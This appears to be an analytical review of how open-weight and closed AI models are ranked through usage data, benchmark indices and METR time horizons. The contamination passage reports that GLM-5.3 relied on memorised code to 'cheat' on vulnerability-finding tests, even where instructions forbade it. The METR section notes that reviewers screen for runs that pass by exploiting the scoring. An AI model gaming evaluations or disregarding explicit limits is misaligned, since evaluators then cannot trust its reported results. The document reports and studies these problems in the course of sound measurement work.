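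Individual models quickly lose their places in usage rankings. Of the five most used models in OpenRouter's ranking of 9 September, only Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was still in the top five at the end of November. The same four developers, Tencent, OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, held all five places on both dates, though by November mostly with newer models. Over a longer period, the leading developers change too. The investor Tunguz writes that DeepSeek's early lead among open models passed to MiniMax and Kimi around the turn of the year, before models from Xiaomi, Qwen, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again.

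### Whether token shares agree with Hub counts

Lambert and Brand claim that all usage data correlate strongly with Hub downloads, but they give no correlation coefficient. The trends do agree at the country level. By early 2026, Chinese models were well ahead in downloads and had about 70 percent of new derivatives and 72.7 percent of the tokens Lambert and Brand recorded for open models on OpenRouter.

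The agreement is much weaker for developers. The table compares the OpenRouter totals from Aubakirova and colleagues, for the year to November 2025, with Lambert and Brand's cumulative Hub downloads as of early 2026.

| Developer | Tokens on OpenRouter | Downloads from the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.4 trillion | 128 million |
| Qwen | 5.6 trillion | 942 million |
| Meta (Llama) | 4.0 trillion | 476 million |
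| Mistral | 2.9 trillion | 124 million |

DeepSeek's models processed about two and a half times as many tokens on OpenRouter as Qwen's, but Qwen's had about seven times as many downloads. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Many people can run a small Qwen model on their own computer, which adds to its downloads but not to OpenRouter's token count. Few can run DeepSeek's largest models, so most people pay a company to run them, which adds many tokens but few downloads. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing token share, but cautioned that use of small models may still have grown on people's own machines.

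Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, is an extreme case of heavy use that download counts did not reflect. It had 27.2 percent of open-model tokens in January 2026, but Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in its downloads from the Hub.

Meta shows the opposite pattern. Its share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, yet developers kept basing about a tenth of new derivatives on Llama. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's models may still have processed many tokens without any of them reaching the top ten. Even so, Meta's share did fall steeply. Developers may keep fine-tuning a model they know after most people who pay by the token have moved to a newer one.

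Derivatives also complicate token counts. OpenRouter credits tokens to whoever published the model. TNG, a German consultancy that builds its models by combining versions of DeepSeek's, is credited with 1.13 trillion tokens, more than Moonshot AI or Google's open models had in the same period.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues reject OpenRouter as a source, arguing that its choice of models and its user base are limited and that its figures are skewed towards models unavailable through other services. This objection is strongest for comparisons between open and closed models, since customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can use those companies' services directly. It is weaker for patterns that also appear elsewhere, such as the preference Demirer and colleagues found on Azure for models below the frontier.

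Lambert and Brand's claim therefore holds for broad trends over a year or more, and Longpre and colleagues are right about the ranking of individual developers. The two measures also cover different groups of users. Many tokens and few downloads suggest a large model that people rent, and the reverse suggests a small one that people run themselves or that software fetches automatically. The tools described in Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* show Hub downloads, OpenRouter tokens and benchmark results together for 792 models.

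### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their own customers, which cover closed models far better than OpenRouter does. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so that no researcher had to read them. The team checked these labels against labels people had assigned to a public set of conversations. The sample covers only consumer accounts, not business plans or software that calls OpenAI's models through the API.

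By July 2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Nearly 80 percent of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information, or writing. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages, and games and roleplay for less than 1 percent. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in a year.

These results differ greatly from OpenRouter's, where programming and roleplay dominate. Part of the difference comes from counting messages, since a short question about cooking counts as much as a request containing thousands of lines of code. Most of the rest arises because OpenRouter serves developers and the applications they build, while most ChatGPT users are members of the public. Neither record shows what people in general want from AI, but ChatGPT's comes closer to showing what consumers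 want.

Anthropic publishes its usage figures in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. For the September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations from the Claude app and a million API requests from business customers. An automated system matched each one to a job task on a list kept by the US Department of Labor. Programming and mathematics made up 36 percent of conversations in the app and 44 percent of API requests.

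The index also separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. The share of app conversations in which the user gives an instruction and expects a finished result, the most delegated kind, rose from 27 to 39 percent in the eight months to August 2025. Automation made up 77 percent of use among API customers, partly because companies call the API from software, often with nobody present to discuss the answer.

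Delegation in the app then fell. In the index's January 2026 report, which used November 2025 data, automation had dropped from 49 to 45 percent and augmentation had risen from 47 to 52 percent. Users delegated less even though Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, between the two samples. Anthropic suggested that new features in the app might explain the change.

### What coding and delegation show about ability

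When people keep paying for a model to write code, the model is probably good enough at some of that work to be worth the price. A rise in coding's share of use is weaker evidence, because the share can rise without any improvement in the models if more programmers join the service or people with other needs leave. Usage records also don't show whether the work succeeded. An agent that fails four times before succeeding uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

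Usage is better evidence of quality when customers choose to spend more. For most of 2025, Anthropic received more than 60 percent of spending on programming through OpenRouter, even though customers could switch to a cheaper model by changing one line of code. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens. Programmers apparently saw a difference that the benchmarks didn't measure, which may have been quality but could also have been reliability, speed or trust in the company.

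Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that lasting use can reveal a real advance. They grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were still using it later. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. They infer that these models were the first to solve certain problems and that the people who had those problems stayed.

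This is plausible, but early users may also be more committed in general, and changing a working system takes effort even when a better model exists. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models sent more than 90 percent of their requests to one model, and they interpret the remaining requests as experiments. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, its use mainly replaced use of older Sonnet models and hardly affected other developers' models. This loyalty could come from satisfaction or habit, and retention figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

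### How price, free access and defaults drive use

Price can change token shares within days, even when the models stay the same. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced price cuts of 80 percent for Luna, the cheapest model in the series, and 20 percent for Terra, the mid-range model. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* examined a period when both were discounted, from 27 July to 14 August. Daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra, but only 1.1 times for Sol, which was not discounted.

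Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other developers, so a ranking by tokens would have shown it pulling ahead of its rivals because of a discount. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model stayed with it, so some of the effect lasted.

Economists summarise such responses as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1 percent change in price. The two OpenRouter studies arrive at very different estimates because they compare different things:

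- Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Expensive models also tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about thirteen times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still processed more tokens.
- Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model at prices that change from day to day. A price 10 percent lower led to slightly more than 10 percent more use. Quality cannot explain this difference, since the model is identical, but some customers may simply have moved from one host to another.

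The second comparison is better evidence of how price affects a model's use at a particular host, though it probably overstates the effect on total use.

Free access affects usage even more obviously. Two of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's September ranking were free variants of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax's M3. In 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of programming use because it had been giving its coding model away. When xAI later offered a model for free through several consumer applications, programming's share of its use fell within a few weeks from over 80 percent, while the shares of technology, roleplay and academic topics grew. This shift reflected who had free access to the model rather than its capability.

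Default settings also affect usage, because many people use whichever model an application has selected for them. Aubakirova and colleagues partly credit wide distribution for the heavy use of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company that puts its model into a popular phone, browser or office program can gain millions of users who never compared it with another. Defaults affect OpenRouter's records less than most, because its customers choose a model for each application, but the people who use those applications usually can't choose the model themselves.

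Employers can raise token counts too. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) refers to a period of "tokenmaxxing" at technology companies such as Meta, when heavy use of AI became a goal in itself. Experts it quotes thought this had ended by June. While it lasted, part of the growth in tokens came from employees trying to use more AI, whether or not it helped them.

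### When activity grows faster than results

In software development, researchers can check what all this activity produces, because programmers leave public records of both their work and their finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, in a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At the upper end, each release therefore involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

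Some of the extra work may have improved the software without leading to more releases, and some may appear in later ones. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks, and these steps can delay a release however fast AI writes the code. AI tools also make it easy to produce code that nobody uses.

The gap between coding activity and finished products matters for token counts because much of the use on OpenRouter is programming. Token counts measure the text going into and out of a model, which is even further from a finished product than coding activity is. If a company doubles the tokens it uses for programming, it may be releasing twice as much software, slightly more, or none at all. Counting releases measures results more directly, but a release can contain anything from one small correction to a year's work.

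## Benchmark scores combined into one scale

Downloads, derivative models and token usage show what people do with models. Benchmarks test the models themselves, including closed ones, so their scores come much closer to measuring the capability frontier. But a single benchmark is useful only for a while, and several groups now combine many of them into one scale. On these scales, the best open-weight models are usually three to eight months behind the best closed ones. This estimated gap depends on which tests are used and what counts as catching up.

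### Why single benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark can no longer separate models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly, which researchers call saturation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, compares five models on several tests. Their scores ranged from 97 to 100 percent on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and from 42 to 80 percent on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview look about equally able on the maths problems alone, but Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high on PortBench.

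Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page in the research group's database of models, lists a score of 5 percent for the model on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, when it ranked second of the 148 models in the database. A year later the best score on the same problems was 100 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 61st of 240.

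Test material also leaks into training data, which researchers call contamination. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Some of these successes were still genuine, because the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. Cutting off internet access does not help, because the model has already memorized the code. GLM-5.3 also kept using remembered code in separate tests that explicitly forbade it.

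The third problem is that developers choose which results to publish. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Another selection of benchmarks could have made Kimi K3 look stronger or weaker against these models. Developers also choose the test conditions. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the release, notes that Moonshot AI ran every test at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of its rivals. Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

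### Item response theory as CAISI uses it

Averaging many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them, but a plain average treats an easy test like a hard one and cannot compare models that took different tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both problems. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

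p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance approaches 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty and 0 percent as ability falls below it.

The formula gives odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, equal to e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. The theory therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

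CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from a table of which tasks each model solved and which it failed. A computer searches for the values that fit the table best. It has to estimate abilities and difficulties together, because a task is hard if able models fail it, and a model is able if it solves hard tasks.

A combined scale lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model B only on a new one, and model C on both. If A's odds of success on the old tasks are a third of C's, and B's odds on the new tasks are three times C's, then B's odds should be nine times A's on any task. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that both benchmarks measure the same general ability.

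Large benchmarks would dominate the result if every task counted equally. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects, has 489 tasks, about sixteen times as many as OTIS-AIME 2025. CAISI therefore gives each benchmark in a domain the same weight, and each domain the same weight overall. In May 2026 it used five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but a programmer who cares little about competition maths would weight the domains differently and might rank the models differently.

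### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the models after it

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 14 times under CAISI's later rule of ten times the odds per 400 points.

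On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 13 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60 percent of the time. But where DeepSeek V4 Pro already succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than five percentage points, so easy tests make a large difference in ability look small.

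The table gives some of the scores behind the estimate, in percent except for the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
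| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them.

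V4 Pro's weak results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit the suspicion that its public scores may overstate its ability, but they do not prove contamination. These two tests also leave more room for models to differ than the maths tests do. V4 Pro did just as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose puzzles come from a public training site, which suggests a real weakness in that kind of work. Under either explanation, CAISI's figure is a better guide than DeepSeek's to how V4 Pro will do on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

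Random error matters much less here than the choice of tests. If GPT-5 had about the same ability as V4 Pro, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress.

CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored only 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

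The change from eight months to six may be partly due to CAISI's new selection of benchmarks, and may not mean that Chinese developers were catching up. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and maths. GLM-5.2's clearest advantage was in cybersecurity. CAISI's July list of benchmarks no longer included abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

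CAISI's later reports cover only cybersecurity. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from the browser test alone.

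*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the most recent CAISI assessment to 17 September 2026. The assessment describes GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an estimated lag of about four months behind leading American systems.

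### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI's version of item response theory assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drops this assumption. It works with whole benchmarks rather than single tasks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b · [C_m − D_b])

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with ability near 145.4 more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range, so it saturates sooner.

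On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores relative to these two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI score. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, also uses the scale to forecast progress and to look for sudden accelerations, which a single benchmark can't show once models reach its ceiling.

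In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. By November the highest score was 173. Epoch AI had found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points per year, so a rise of 12 points in about five months is unusually fast. A point or two of that rise may come from Epoch AI re-estimating every score when new results arrive. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 149.9 in May to 152 in November, although the model had not changed.

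Critics object that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. Epoch AI replies that it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. These sources reduce the bias but do not remove it, and they do not help when a developer has tuned a model to the public benchmarks that everyone uses. Epoch AI accepts the criticism about tuning and cites evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.

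A single number also hides specialised abilities. An excellent maths model can have a low ECI if it does badly at everything else. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show where a model is unusually strong. They cannot show whether AI as a whole is better at maths than at programming, because the method scales each domain to the same general level.

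### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so conditions are similar for all models and developers cannot leave out a bad result. According to Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, which cover areas including office work, business software, programming, professional documents, physics and scientific research. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. OpenAI's latest release, GPT-6.2, had taken second place earlier that month (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 35 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 33.

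The index's main weakness is that its scores are not comparable over time. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they saturate, and scores then fall even though the models have improved. Lambert and Brand recorded 68.4 for the best Chinese open model in January 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed the best open-weight models at 54. By November the best scored 46. Plotted together, these scores would make open-weight models look a third less capable after ten months.

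A change of tests can also alter the apparent gap between models. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By the end of November, the gap was 18 points. The new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, is stronger, but the harder tests probably also widened the gap.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a second measure, the Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put old and new models on one scale. It is better for studying change over time. The Intelligence Index uses tests that are harder and closer to real work, so it is more useful for choosing among current models.

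### Arena's votes

Arena ranks models by its visitors' blind votes instead of by tests with correct answers. It turns these votes into scores with almost the same formula that CAISI uses, except that it compares each model with a rival model instead of with a task. A model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote between them, and a model that is 100 points ahead wins about 64 percent of the time.

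This method has no ceiling, and visitors bring new requests every day, so developers cannot simply memorise the answers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding ranking within hours of its launch in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. Interconnects reports that this was the ranking for building web pages and similar interfaces, and that Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In the same month, it was far behind the leading models in AISI and CAISI's cyber tests. These results can all be correct, because making good-looking web pages and developing working browser attacks require different abilities.

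Voters may also reward qualities other than ability. When Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 led Arena's open models in July 2025, Arena attributed its growing popularity to answers that were "humorous without sounding too robotic", according to Silicon UK's *China AI Models Top Open-Source Rankings* (2025). Arena has responded by adjusting its scores for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. It made this adjustment the default in May 2025, which shifted the whole scale so much that Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to older scores to compare them with newer ones.

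*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and Arena measures each with some random error, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The study also found that closed models appeared in more votes than open ones, which gave their developers more data on what voters like.

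Arena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, and that a developer is not treated unfairly just because another submits more versions for testing. New votes on the released version gradually correct a score that was too high by chance. But if a developer used the private tests to find the version voters like most, the score stays higher even though the model may be no more capable.

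### Why estimates of the lag differ

A lag is easier to understand than a difference in points, and it can be compared across indices with different scales. The table lists the main estimates from the past year or so.

| Source | Comparison | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed | ECI | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American | 16 benchmarks, some not public | 8 |
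| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | ECI | 4 to 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | 15 benchmarks, some not public | 6 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed | Time horizons | 4.4 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and American | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
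| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed | Progress Index | 3 |

CAISI compares countries and most others compare open with closed models, but this explains little of the difference in their results because the best Chinese models have usually been open-weight. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

The choice between public and private tests matters much more. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The contrast is even greater for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and put its lag at 2.2 months, while CAISI put it at eight months.

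Estimates of the lag also depend on how researchers define catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. This rule counts a statistical tie as catching up, and it gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. For example, when Kimi K2.6 was released in April, it scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Under the more lenient rule, measuring an open model less precisely makes a tie with the frontier more likely, so its lag appears shorter.

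The average gap in Epoch AI's comparison was 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far, which is closer to the strict rule's result than to the headline figure of four months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, used a simpler rule, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He looked up each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index and found the first closed model that had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, so one strong release can change the estimate by months.

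Lags also differ by ability. In a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

Even within cybersecurity, estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The US government puts it at about four months, according to The Straits Times, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The choice of tests may explain this difference too. When Epoch AI first built the index, it used about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measured how well a model constructs attacks, which is only one part of cybersecurity.

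Three to four months is therefore a fair estimate for tasks that resemble public benchmarks, and six to eight months is more realistic for hard or unfamiliar work. Both may understate the distance to the capability frontier, because closed developers do not always release their strongest models. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public results, and Raschka compares only models that the public can use.

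## Long tasks, real work and unsolved problems

Benchmark indices rank models, but a ten-point lead does not correspond to any particular amount of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best public models went from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Records of real research work give much lower figures, but AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Some of the strongest models don't appear in any public test because their developers have not released them.

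### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

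Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting the scoring. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = σ(β · [ln h − ln t])

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability is 50 percent. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. It should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80 percent reliability is 30 minutes. The formula closely resembles the one CAISI uses for ability and difficulty, but here a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to complete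 it.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

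The human times are those of newcomers, and METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. However, counting only successful attempts may make the times too short, because the people who would have needed longest may have given up.

### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and tested 13 models on 170 tasks. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

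Models then became too capable for METR's set of tasks. To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and it had few that were long enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

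In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new task set that includes much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

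The two end points imply slightly slower growth than a doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which over the 20 months from March 2025 is one every 4.2 months. A doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours. Part of the difference is rounding, because starting from 50 minutes instead of an hour shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months. The 3.6-month figure probably comes from a trend line fitted to many models, and that line need not pass through the first and last.

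A more serious difficulty is that the two end points come from different tasks. A horizon describes how a model performs on a particular set of tasks, so the figures for March 2025 don't show how the models of that time would have done on the new set. The doubling time would be 3.5 months if their horizon on the new tasks had been half an hour, and 5.3 months if it had been two hours.

When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on an enlarged task set in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The November change could matter more because the added tasks are much longer. Even so, a doubling time of seven months would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours by November, so growth has very probably sped up since the original paper.

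Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be why some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 was fast. It doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, which started above 30 minutes.

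### Tidy tasks and everyday research

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own published list of differences. Software can score every task automatically, and none involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake severely. Witkin concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

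METR found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete in other fields, though starting from different levels. But models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The growth rate may therefore carry over to ordinary work better than the task lengths themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to these figures, crosses 50 percent at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This estimate is crude because there are only two points for each month. It suggests that the horizon doubled about every five months, not much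 slower than on METR's tasks, but that by October it was only about a twelfth as long as on those tasks.

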